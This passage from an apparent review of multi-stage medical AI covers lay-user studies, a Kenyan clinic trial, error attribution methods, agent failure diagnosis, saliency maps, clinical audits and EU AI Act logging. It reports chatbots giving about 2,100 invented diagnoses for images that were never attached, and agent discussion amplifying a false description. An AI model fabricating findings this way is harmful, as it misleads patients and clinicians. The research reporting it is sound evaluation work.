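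A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, an agent initially chose the right option about a pathology image but described the specimen's label as a surgical clamp. Later discussion amplified the false description. A reviewer who saw only the agent's first choice would have missed this error.

Written steps are still useful to a clinician because she can check each claim against the patient's record. If the text mentions a fever and the patient had none, she has found an error, whether or not the fever influenced the diagnosis. But correct claims don't show her why the system chose one diagnosis over another.

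### Lay users and the loss in conversation

The gatekeeper in the MAI-DxO test had the full case file and answered specific questions in clinical language. Members of the public may not know which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how well people do with a model's help. In late 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Each participant had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

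The study measured performance at several points, which shows where the information was lost. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's suggestions during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

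On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the model's suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

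The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random.

Participants with a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, where most people searched the internet or used their own knowledge. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action, and only 43.0% of all participants chose correctly. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, so their own errors were part of the problem.

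The researchers also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. These identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario did not predict people's results. A high score with a simulated patient, such as MAI-DxO's, is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform with the public.

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better ones would help real users or only widen the gap. The results suggest where extra stages might be useful. An opening stage that questions the patient, as a doctor does when taking a history, could reduce the first loss. A final stage that gives one clear recommendation could reduce the second. The study tested neither stage, because the participants who had a model used it through an ordinary chat window.

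### A diagnosis from a missing image

The National reports that Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked GPT-5, Claude and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs without attaching any image. He varied the age, sex and race of 12 imaginary patients and collected 11,700 responses. The models replied that there was no image in about 82% of the responses and gave a diagnosis anyway in the other 18%, or roughly 2,100.

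Because the images were missing, the models could base these diagnoses only on the wording of the question and the patient's description. Claude gave melanoma in nearly every response about a mole on a 65-year-old white man, although very few moles are cancerous. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients when asked about a chest X-ray. The test covered only questions with a missing image, so it doesn't support the article's suggestion that almost one in five AI diagnoses could be false or misleading.

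The failure is still serious for someone whose upload didn't work. Eye screening systems check the photograph before they grade it, but a general chatbot may have no separate stage for this. A few lines of ordinary code could confirm that a message contains an image before the model answers. This check would have stopped all 2,100 invented diagnoses, but it would not catch an image that shows the wrong part of the body or is too dark to interpret.

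### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

In AI Consult, the language model comes after the clinician. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer fills in the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o checks the entries and shows a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns, along with written advice that the officer can follow or ignore.

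One of them, identified as Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said she would have sent him home, but the tool's check led her to refer him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether such cases lead to better health overall. In 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the officer was in.

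Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the raw difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures and concluded that any real benefit is probably modest.

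The tool did improve the officers' records. Among 2,000 consultations the physicians reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and ratings for the treatment plan and the notes improved by similar amounts. The model cost about 4 cents per patient. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical guidance to develop the tool, and two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda. Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in the study.

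Better advice may not have produced healthier patients partly because officers often did not follow it fully. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, the physicians rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But the officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, though an officer may have had reasons that were not recorded. As in the Oxford study, the model gave good advice, but much of the benefit seems to have been lost afterwards.

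## Tracing a wrong result to its cause

When treatment fails in a clinic that uses AI Consult, the cause may be the model's advice, an officer who ignored good advice, or a symptom that nobody entered in the record. Error attribution means working out which stage, input or person caused a wrong result. It should be easier in a multi-stage system, because developers can inspect what each stage passed to the next. But an intermediate output shows only what a stage did, so developers also have to work out what would have happened if the stage had done something else.

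### Counting losses and testing repairs

The simplest method is to record which stage missed each case, as Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues did for the fundus cascade. Suppose a system with two hard gates screens 200 people who have a disease. Stage 1 wrongly stops 20 of them. Stage 2 receives the other 180 and misses 18, so the system finds 162, a sensitivity of 81%. By this count, stage 1 is slightly worse because it misses two more cases than stage 2.

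Oracle substitution replaces a stage's output with the correct output to measure how many missed patients the system would catch if that stage were fixed. With stage 1's output corrected, all 200 patients reach stage 2. The 20 extra patients are hard cases, perhaps with faint lesions or blurred photographs, and stage 2 misses half of them.

| | Patients found (of 200) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| System as built | 162 | |
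| Perfect stage 1 | 172 | 10 |
| Perfect stage 2 | 180 | 18 |
| Both perfect | 200 | 38 |

Stage 1 lost more patients than stage 2, but a perfect stage 2 would save almost twice as many as a perfect stage 1. The gain is therefore the right measure for deciding which stage to improve, while the count is useful for locating the wrong output in one patient's record. The two gains add up to only 28 because the other 10 patients need both stages repaired. These gains are upper limits, since no real repair will make a stage perfect, and a full test would also report the change in false alarms.

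Another method is to run a single-stage model on the same patients. Suppose it misses 36 of the 200, including 26 of the 38 that the two-stage system missed and 10 that the two-stage system found. The single-stage model found the other 12 of the 38, so their images probably contained enough evidence, and the staged design or its training is a plausible cause of those misses. For the 26 that both missed, a poor image, a wrong label or a gap in the shared training data is more likely. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting values, would also disagree about some patients, so the comparison needs a second copy of the two-stage system as a control to show how much disagreement is due to chance.

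### Sharing blame when stages interact

Either stage alone would lose ten of the patients in the example, so it is unclear which stage to blame. *DCFA* (2026), which covers systems built from several language-model agents, defines the decisive error as the step whose correction restores the right outcome or, if no single correction does, the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Correcting either stage alone changes nothing for these ten patients, so the definition does not identify a decisive error.

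The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total gain by averaging over the order of repairs. Repairing stage 1 saves 10 patients if it comes first and 20 if stage 2 is already perfect. Repairing stage 2 saves 18 or 28. The shares are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(10+20)=15,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(18+28)=23$$

They add up to 38, since the method splits the ten shared patients equally.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead assign each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Billy had not thrown, the outcome would have depended on Suzy's throw, so $k$ is 1 and her responsibility is 1/2. Billy's is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle.

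Stage 1 is in Suzy's position for the ten shared patients. It gets half the responsibility for each, and stage 2 gets none because it never received them. The totals are then 15 for stage 1 and 18 for stage 2. The rule suits an inquiry into what happened to one patient because it counts only failures that occurred. A developer planning repairs also has to consider stage 2's failures on the shared patients, which will occur once stage 1 passes those patients on.

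Neither set of shares predicts what a repair will achieve. Stage 1's share is 15, but no repair of stage 1 saves exactly 15 patients. *Shapley Sets* (2023) makes a similar criticism with the formula $X_1+2X_2X_3$. If all three values go from 0 to 1, each gets an equal Shapley share of the result, although returning $X_2$ to 0 would lower the result twice as much as returning $X_1$ to 0. The paper recommends giving interacting components a joint score. In the two-stage example, a developer could report 10 patients for stage 1 alone, 18 for stage 2 alone and 10 for both together. These figures are easier to act on than the shares.

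With more stages, a wrong result may have no single decisive cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions. In such cases, better records can't identify a decisive step, and responsibility can only be assigned to the whole set of agents.

### CheXpercept: correcting the earlier answers

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a form of oracle substitution to test 14 vision-language models on chest X-rays. Its 10,400 questions about 2,100 X-rays follow the order in which a radiologist works. A model first classifies a given abnormality, such as fluid around the lung, as present or absent. It then assesses whether an outline drawn around the abnormality needs correcting, selects a correction, and describes the abnormality's spread, location, severity and balance between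 left and right. Six medical experts selected the outlines and checked the questions.

Choi and colleagues scored every model in two ways. With errors passed on, a mistake at one stage makes every later stage count as wrong. With errors corrected, the researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one before asking the next question. These are the averages for the 14 models:

| Stage | Errors passed on | Errors corrected | Gain (points) |
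|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the outline | 43.6% | 50.5% | 6.9 |
| Correcting the outline | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| Describing the abnormality | 5.4% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

Each gain is the improvement at that stage when all the earlier answers are right, whereas the gains in the worked example measured the effect of one repair on the final result.

Choi and colleagues attribute the small gain of 1.1 points to a basic inability to correct outlines, and that seems right. Even with the right answers supplied, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed this stage for only 10.9% of X-rays. The stage is strict, since a model has to get three questions right to pass. GPT-5.4 chose the best of four corrected outlines 69.9% of the time, but it identified all the points where the outline should expand in only 22.1% of cases.

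They also conclude that the other two stages are more vulnerable to earlier mistakes, but the evidence for that is weaker because part of each gain comes from the scoring. Judging the outline is a yes-or-no question, and at 50.5% the models did no better than guessing. The published scores imply that the models had missed an average of 14% of the abnormal X-rays at the first stage. When errors were passed on, all of those X-rays counted as wrong at the second stage too, but once errors were corrected, a model that guessed would get half of them right, a gain of 7 points. The scoring alone could therefore explain the whole 6.9-point gain, even if no earlier mistake had misled a model.

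The same problem affects the 10-point gain in describing the abnormality. At that stage, the X-ray shows the correct outline whatever the model answered before, so an earlier mistake can mislead the model only through the record of the conversation. Separating the two effects would require a third test in which the models continue from their own mistakes but each stage is scored separately.

The gains from correcting earlier stages also depend on how capable the later stage is. General open-source models gained an average of 13.9 points in describing the abnormality, and medical ones gained 2.0. The medical models mostly failed at this stage even when given the right answers to the earlier ones, so their smaller gain does not show that they were more resistant to earlier errors.

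### When a repair makes the result worse

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) showed that correcting a stage can make the final result worse, although it can't in the worked example. The researchers studied a program that captions everyday photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what the photograph seems to contain, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a ranker picks the best one. Online workers corrected each stage's output for 1,000 photographs, the researchers ran the rest of the program on the corrections, and other workers judged the new captions.

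| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The difference is only about seven photographs and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. A later stage tuned to an earlier stage's usual mistakes can fail when those mistakes disappear.

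The program's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but improving the ranker did. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, and learning this early could save months of work on the wrong stage. The ranker was also limited, since for 19.2% of photographs most workers found no suitable caption among its ten best.

Improving one stage of a diagnostic system can make its diagnoses worse. In Koh and colleagues' knee experiment, leakage sometimes caused the system to make worse diagnoses from true findings than from predicted ones. A hospital that improves one stage of a working system therefore needs to retest the whole system, even if the new stage does better on every test of that stage alone.

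### Finding the faulty agent

Language-model agents produce a written record of every step, and another model can read the whole record to look for an error. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this on 215 failures of a non-medical system that stores and retrieves memories. The model attributed the error to the final answering stage 74% of the time. Repairs based on its diagnoses recovered 32% of the failures, excluding yes-or-no questions, compared with 31% for answering again step by step and 60% for checking one stage at a time.

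The 31% matters because a language model may succeed on a second try by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each corrected rerun with a placebo rerun that lacks the correction, and credits the correction only with the difference. An ordinary image network gives the same output each time, so it doesn't need this control. If most errors in a test set happen at the last step, a rule that always blames that step will score well without examining the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a method credit only if it beats such rules.

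Asking a model to predict how the system would perform without one of its agents is also unreliable. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared such predictions with real runs on a planning task set in the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the system failed. Actually removing one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as testing many combinations, with a fraction of the computation. In a medical system, Lu and colleagues found that agents that improved diagnostic accuracy could make the system's ethical behaviour worse, so an agent's importance depends on what the researchers measure.

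In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in a simulated medical team. Three agents, acting as a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist, planned robot-assisted walking therapy for invented patients, all children with cerebral palsy. The errors included a doctor who misreported pain, a sensor that gave a false reading and a parent who pressed for too many sessions. An attribution counted as correct only if it named every faulty component and no others.

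A single model that read the whole record was correct in 17% of 150 trials. The researchers then had the three agents vote on the cause, with different amounts of preparation. The results with the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were:

| What each agent did before voting | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Read its own log | 32% |
| Also wrote its own assessment | 63% |
| Also read the other agents' assessments | 58% |
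| Also questioned the other agents | 42% |

Discussion reduced accuracy. With two other models, independent votes also did better than the single reader, by 47% to 32% and by 31% to 13%. But the comparison gave the votes an advantage, because the counting rule selected as many components as the researchers had planted errors, a number that nobody investigating a real failure would have. The single reader had to decide how many components to name.

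The single reader was especially poor at tracing errors to the start of the process. With DeepSeek, it correctly identified the doctor as the source of the error in only 2 of the 60 trials where the doctor was at fault. It usually blamed a later agent or found no fault.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues covers real medical questions, but it counts faults without testing which ones caused wrong answers. The most common fault, agents repeating their initial views, occurred in nearly every case, so it must have occurred in most of the correctly answered cases too. The audit does show that reliance on an agent's role instead of its evidence rose from 35% of checks at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third. Researchers would have to correct this fault and rerun the cases to find out whether it changes diagnoses.

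Such tests need separate, recorded steps. *CausalFlow* (2026), whose test cases include medical questions that require web browsing, notes that ordinary written reasoning has no identifiable points at which to intervene.

### When there is only one network

Developers have to infer the causes of a single-stage network's errors from how its answers vary. One method is subgroup analysis, which compares error rates between groups of patients. Hooper and colleagues used this method to show that a classifier for collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes. Subgroup analysis can provide strong evidence of a shortcut, but only across many patients.

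Suppose a network misses 10% of diseased eyes photographed with one camera and 30% with another. If the patients are otherwise alike and the second camera never helps, the share of its misses that are due to the camera is

$$\frac{0.30-0.10}{0.30}=\frac23$$

If the network missed a patient imaged with the second camera, the probability that the camera caused the miss is therefore two-thirds. The analysis can't show whether it did so for that particular patient.

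A saliency map is meant to explain an individual result by colouring each part of the image according to its estimated influence on the network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check of these maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. The map should then change completely, but with some popular methods it barely did. Such a map mostly reflects edges in the image and would look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing.

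Medical images gave similar results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods, and each failed at least one of the study's criteria. All eight were worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained for that purpose, and most gave less consistent results. The study recommends using a detection or segmentation network when a clinic needs to locate an abnormality. Djoumessi and colleagues' more recent comparison of built-in patches with added heatmaps is consistent with this advice.

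A saliency map can still give a clue to the cause. If it highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, that is worth investigating. Even when it highlights the lesion, the network may have misclassified it. The map is least useful for missed disease, because a healthy result has no particular place in the image to highlight.

Altering the image comes closest to a causal test of one patient's diagnosis. A developer can cover a chest tube in the image, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the diagnosis may have depended on something in that area, or the grey patch may have changed the result because the training images contained no such patches. To help tell which, the developer should also cover an equal area elsewhere. The result applies only to the change the developer thought to make.

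A more drastic version replaces the entire image with noise. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that general models could keep nearly their original accuracy after this change. If a model gives one patient the same diagnosis with noise as with the scan, the text alone was enough to produce that diagnosis, but the scan may still have influenced the model when it was present.

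Developers can also give a single model part of the answer. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) gave medical models a box around the relevant area of the image and an expert's description of it. One model's accuracy when reasoning step by step improved by 14.6%, which suggests that misreading the image had caused some of its errors. But an expert's description may also give away some of the diagnosis, so the gain could overstate how much misreading contributed.

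*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) reached a different conclusion by sorting wrong answers about brain scans into types. It attributed 51% to faulty reasoning, 27% to misperceived images, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge. It also used different models, images and methods. Sorting errors this way relies on the explanations that models write, which may not match how they reached their answers. As the worked example shows, the most common type of error is not necessarily the most useful to fix.

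### The operator, the label and the clinician

Some wrong results arise when the input is captured, before the model runs. In the Danish practices, RetinaLyze missed retinopathy in five photographs, two of which human checkers had judged ungradable. The best test is to take a better photograph and run the same software on it. If the new result is correct, the original photograph probably caused the error. The operator and the lack of a working quality check then both contributed, since a working check would have prompted the operator to take another photograph.

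The reference label may also be wrong. Choi and colleagues had experts re-examine X-rays labelled as normal, because a few might contain subtle abnormalities. Suppose an expert reviews the 38 missed patients in the worked example and decides that 6 are healthy. The system has then found 162 of 194 patients, and its sensitivity rises from 81% to 83.5% without any change to the software. The expert should also review some of the 162 and some of the other people the system cleared, without knowing its answers, because a review of only the missed patients can correct labels only in the system's favour.

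Developers can include the clinician's action in the same calculation as another stage. If doctors refer nine in ten of the patients whom the system flags, about 146 of the 200 get a referral. A perfect stage 1 would add 9 referrals and a perfect stage 2 about 16. Doctors who acted on every flag would also add about 16, with no change to the software. In the Kenyan trial, officers often did not follow sound advice fully, so the gain from full compliance may be larger there. But doctors may ignore a system because it has given them too many false alarms, in which case the software is partly the cause.

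Automated methods may miss a person's role in a wrong result. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' simulation, the parent was at fault in 50 trials for each model. After discussion, the agents' votes matched the exact causes in 31 of those trials with DeepSeek, but in only 5 and 0 with the other two models.

A person can also cause an error without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility, given what a person knew or should have known before acting. In their example, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. By this standard, a nurse who sends a patient home after a false "no retinopathy" result deserves little blame if the software accepted a poor photograph without a warning. She deserves more if the software did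 show a warning and the clinic had trained her to refer patients in that case.

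## Records, audits and changes to a component

Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can reconstruct and test what a system did in a given case. It depends partly on the number of stages and partly on what the developer and the clinic choose to store. For example, if a nurse sent a patient home months ago, nobody can tell whether the software warned her about the photograph unless the clinic kept a record.

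### What an auditor needs for one patient

If a patient loses sight in one eye a year after screening software cleared her, an auditor would want the following records. The four kinds of learned system can supply them to different degrees.

| Record | Single network | Separate stages | Concept bottleneck | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, including rejected attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
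| Quality score | Only if "ungradable" is a possible answer | Yes, if a stage checks quality | Only if quality is a named finding | Rarely |
| Intermediate outputs | None | One or more per stage | Predicted findings | Messages between agents |
| Thresholds | One, for the final score | One per gate and one for the final score | One, for the final score | Usually none |
| Versions | The network | Every stage and the code between them | The network | The model, its settings and each agent's instructions |
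| Final output | Answer and score | Answer and score | Answer and score | Text, often without a score |
| What the user saw and did | If the clinic's software records it | Same | Same | Same |

A single network can supply everything except intermediate outputs. An auditor who has the original photograph and the exact version of the network can also rerun it easily. Rerunning a pipeline requires the version of each stage that was in use that day. If the developer has since overwritten one, the saved intermediate outputs are the only evidence of what it did. Language models may answer differently on a second run, so their stored text matters more.

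The record should contain scores as well as decisions. An auditor can use a gate's score and threshold to tell whether the later networks received the photograph, whereas a "no disease" result alone could come from a mistake at any stage. In a concept bottleneck, a log that records only "bone spur: yes" omits the exact probability, which may have influenced the diagnosis through leakage.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and version numbers is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the records may not have shown why officers ignored a red alert. Asking officers for a reason each time would help an auditor, but a busy officer might pick the first reason listed without considering it.

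Many hospitals have recorded much less than this. In a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology, *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, 185 respondents had used AI to help with diagnosis. Only 44.4% said they recorded disagreements between the software and the radiologist, and 34.1% said they regularly checked the software's accuracy.

### The medical algorithmic audit on an eye screening system

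Auditors look for patterns across many cases. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a procedure that Raji and colleagues designed for AI in general. Its five steps are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and developers or hospitals can carry them out. The published results for IDx-DR are detailed enough to show how an audit of that system would work.

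Scoping defines what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and which outcomes must never happen. At the hospital in Karlsburg, an auditor would start with how the hospital's use of IDx-DR differed from its use in the American trial, which took place in primary care and allowed retakes and eye drops. The outcome that must never happen might be a negative result for someone with proliferative disease.

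Mapping follows the patient's path before and after the software, from a narrow pupil that spoils the photograph to a referral that the patient ignores. The auditor then ranks the possible failures with an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. Each failure gets a score for how often it happens, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* multiplies the three scores for an AI step in a clinical workflow:

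| Failure | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Human error in interpreting the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The fragile model ranks highest mainly because its failures are hard to detect. Intermediate outputs might make them easier to detect. If a visible lesion map lowered the detection score from 10 to 5, the product would halve. But a pipeline also adds new failures to the list, at least one for every stage and hand-off.

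The scores are subjective. In Liu and colleagues' example, a hip-fracture audit, the auditor scored only severity and frequency, each from 1 to 4, because clinicians could not easily detect most of the failures. Multiplying those two scores would give a catastrophe that happens at most once in six months the same rank as a trivial fault that happens several times a day. The resulting number only helps the auditor decide what to examine first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

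Artifact collection means gathering documents, data and earlier test results. Liu and colleagues recommend collecting these for each component of a multi-component system, such as one that performs segmentation and then classification. For IDx-DR, that would cover the image-quality detectors, the lesion detectors and the step that combines the findings. Liu and colleagues give the training images a low priority, because a network's errors on its training data often have little to do with its errors in use, but they want a way to trace images that the system discarded. This would have let Grzybowski and colleagues see which patients IDx-DR's check had kept out of their Polish study.

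Companies rarely let outsiders examine a model's code. Liu and colleagues consider it nearly as useful to let an auditor submit new cases and see the model's outputs. This works well for finding patterns of error, but if the company returns only the final answer, a pipeline is no easier to audit than a single network.

In the testing step, the auditor reviews individual errors, compares groups of patients and alters images to provoke mistakes. Many of the hip-fracture errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, so the auditor labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. *Holding artificial intelligence to account (2022)*, an editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that the audit also found a drop in sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance.

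To show how groups can be compared, Liu and colleagues use a retinal screening system that Ting and colleagues tested on ten sets of patients. Its sensitivity was at least 91.8% in every set, but its specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. In the set with the lowest specificity, the system therefore wrongly flagged people without referable disease at more than three times the rate in the set with the highest. For IDx-DR, the obvious groupings to compare are age, pupil width, cataract and race. The trial's accuracy figures left out a disproportionate number of Black participants, and each patient's quality result would show whether the software's quality check was the reason. Liu and colleagues caution that small groups and repeated comparisons can produce false patterns, so the auditor needs to confirm any finding in a larger sample.

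Reflection means deciding what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital usually can't change the software, but it can add human checks, stop using the software for some patients or withdraw it. Karlsburg, for instance, could offer eye drops. Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group of patients may leave those patients with worse care. They also suggest that hospitals agree in advance on a minimum level of performance and stop using the system immediately if it falls below that level.

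### From audit plans to monitoring

*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a protocol abstract, so it has no results. It describes plans to apply the audit procedure to DERM, a system that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer at University Hospitals Birmingham, and to interview the people involved to learn whether the audit works in practice. The London test of eight eye screening systems provided some of the information an audit needs, including comparisons by age, but it couldn't trace errors to a component.

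Other evidence comes from checks on systems that hospitals already use. The review *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a test of the Epic sepsis model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. In 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 the vendor had reported. The review also cites work by Kopanitsa on four clinical AI systems in use, whose calibration got worse earlier and more consistently than their ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it scores at 0.3 have the disease.

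Loss of calibration is a particular problem for a chain of stages. Suppose a change of camera lowers all of a gate's scores by a third. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but a diseased eye that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 no longer passes it on. In a soft hand-off, the error carries through to the final probability. A single network can have the same problem, but it has only one set of scores to check. A pipeline's auditor should check the calibration of every stage that passes on a probability or applies a threshold.

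### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Developers can test a stage separately by giving it inputs with known correct outputs, which software engineers call a unit test. This can reveal faults that a test of the final diagnosis would miss, such as a quality check that accepts pictures of eyelids. Abràmoff counts unit testing among the advantages of separate lesion detectors.

Even if every stage passes, the whole system may not. If $s_i$ is the sensitivity of hard gate $i$ on all diseased cases, the tests of the separate gates guarantee only that

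$$\text{sensitivity of the chain}\ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)$$

since each gate may miss different patients. To guarantee 90% with four equally good gates, each would need to reach 97.5%. Showing this takes a lot of patients. With 95% confidence and no misses in the test, a developer needs 119 diseased cases to show that one gate has a sensitivity of at least 97.5%. Showing that the whole chain reaches 90% takes only 29.

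Testing stages separately also leaves the connections between them untested. A stage can do well on every image in its test set and still be unable to process the files it receives in practice, as the Moorfields system was for many images in the HERMES trial.

Developers may also have tuned the stages to each other. If HierarchiRetina's grading network could output "no retinopathy", for example, the same gate might be too strict.

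Testing the Moorfields classifier on perfect hand-drawn maps would measure its performance on inputs it never receives in use. Developers therefore need to test a later stage both on correct inputs and on the real output of the stage before it. A large difference between the results shows that the later stage depends heavily on how well the earlier one works.

### Replacing one stage

The Moorfields team retrained only the segmentation stage for a new scanner, so they did not have to collect thousands of new diagnoses. They still had to test the whole system's referral decisions, because better segmentation maps do not guarantee better referrals.

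Replacing a stage with a better one can make the system worse if the old threshold no longer fits. Suppose an old gate catches 95 of 100 diseased eyes at a threshold of 0.3. Its replacement ranks eyes more accurately, and so has a higher AUC, but it generally gives lower scores. At 0.3 it catches only 88, so the system misses seven more diseased eyes. Choosing a new threshold would solve the problem, but only if someone tests the new system at the old threshold and notices the drop.

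An update to one stage can also make a later, unchanged stage appear to get worse. In the earlier example with 200 diseased patients, stage 2 found 90% of those it received. If stage 1 were perfect, stage 2 would also receive the hard cases and would find only 86%. A hospital that had agreed to stop using stage 2 if its sensitivity fell below 88% would then withdraw the system, even though the update had raised overall sensitivity from 81% to 86%.

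Comparing only total errors before and after an update can hide changes in which patients are missed. Two versions may each miss 20 of the 200 patients, but if the old version found 12 of the patients the new one misses, the update has harmed those 12 and helped 12 others. Rerunning stored cases through both versions reveals these changes in both single-stage and multi-stage systems. Multi-stage systems need more record-keeping, because three stages with four versions each can form 64 combinations, and testing one doesn't cover the others.

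A hospital might also buy a quality check from one company and a grading network from another, then connect them itself. According to Abràmoff's slides, the creator of an autonomous system is liable for its decisions, and the clinician is liable when AI only assists. This is clear enough when one company makes the whole product, but it doesn't determine which creator is liable when a grading network fails on a photograph that another company's quality check should have rejected.

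### Records and components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts most duties on the "provider", whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amended Act requires a provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the law. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The agreement helps the provider take responsibility for the whole system, but it does not itself determine who pays if a patient is harmed.

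*Article 12* of the Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies in detail the minimum the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. For a diagnostic system, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not mention quality scores or intermediate outputs.

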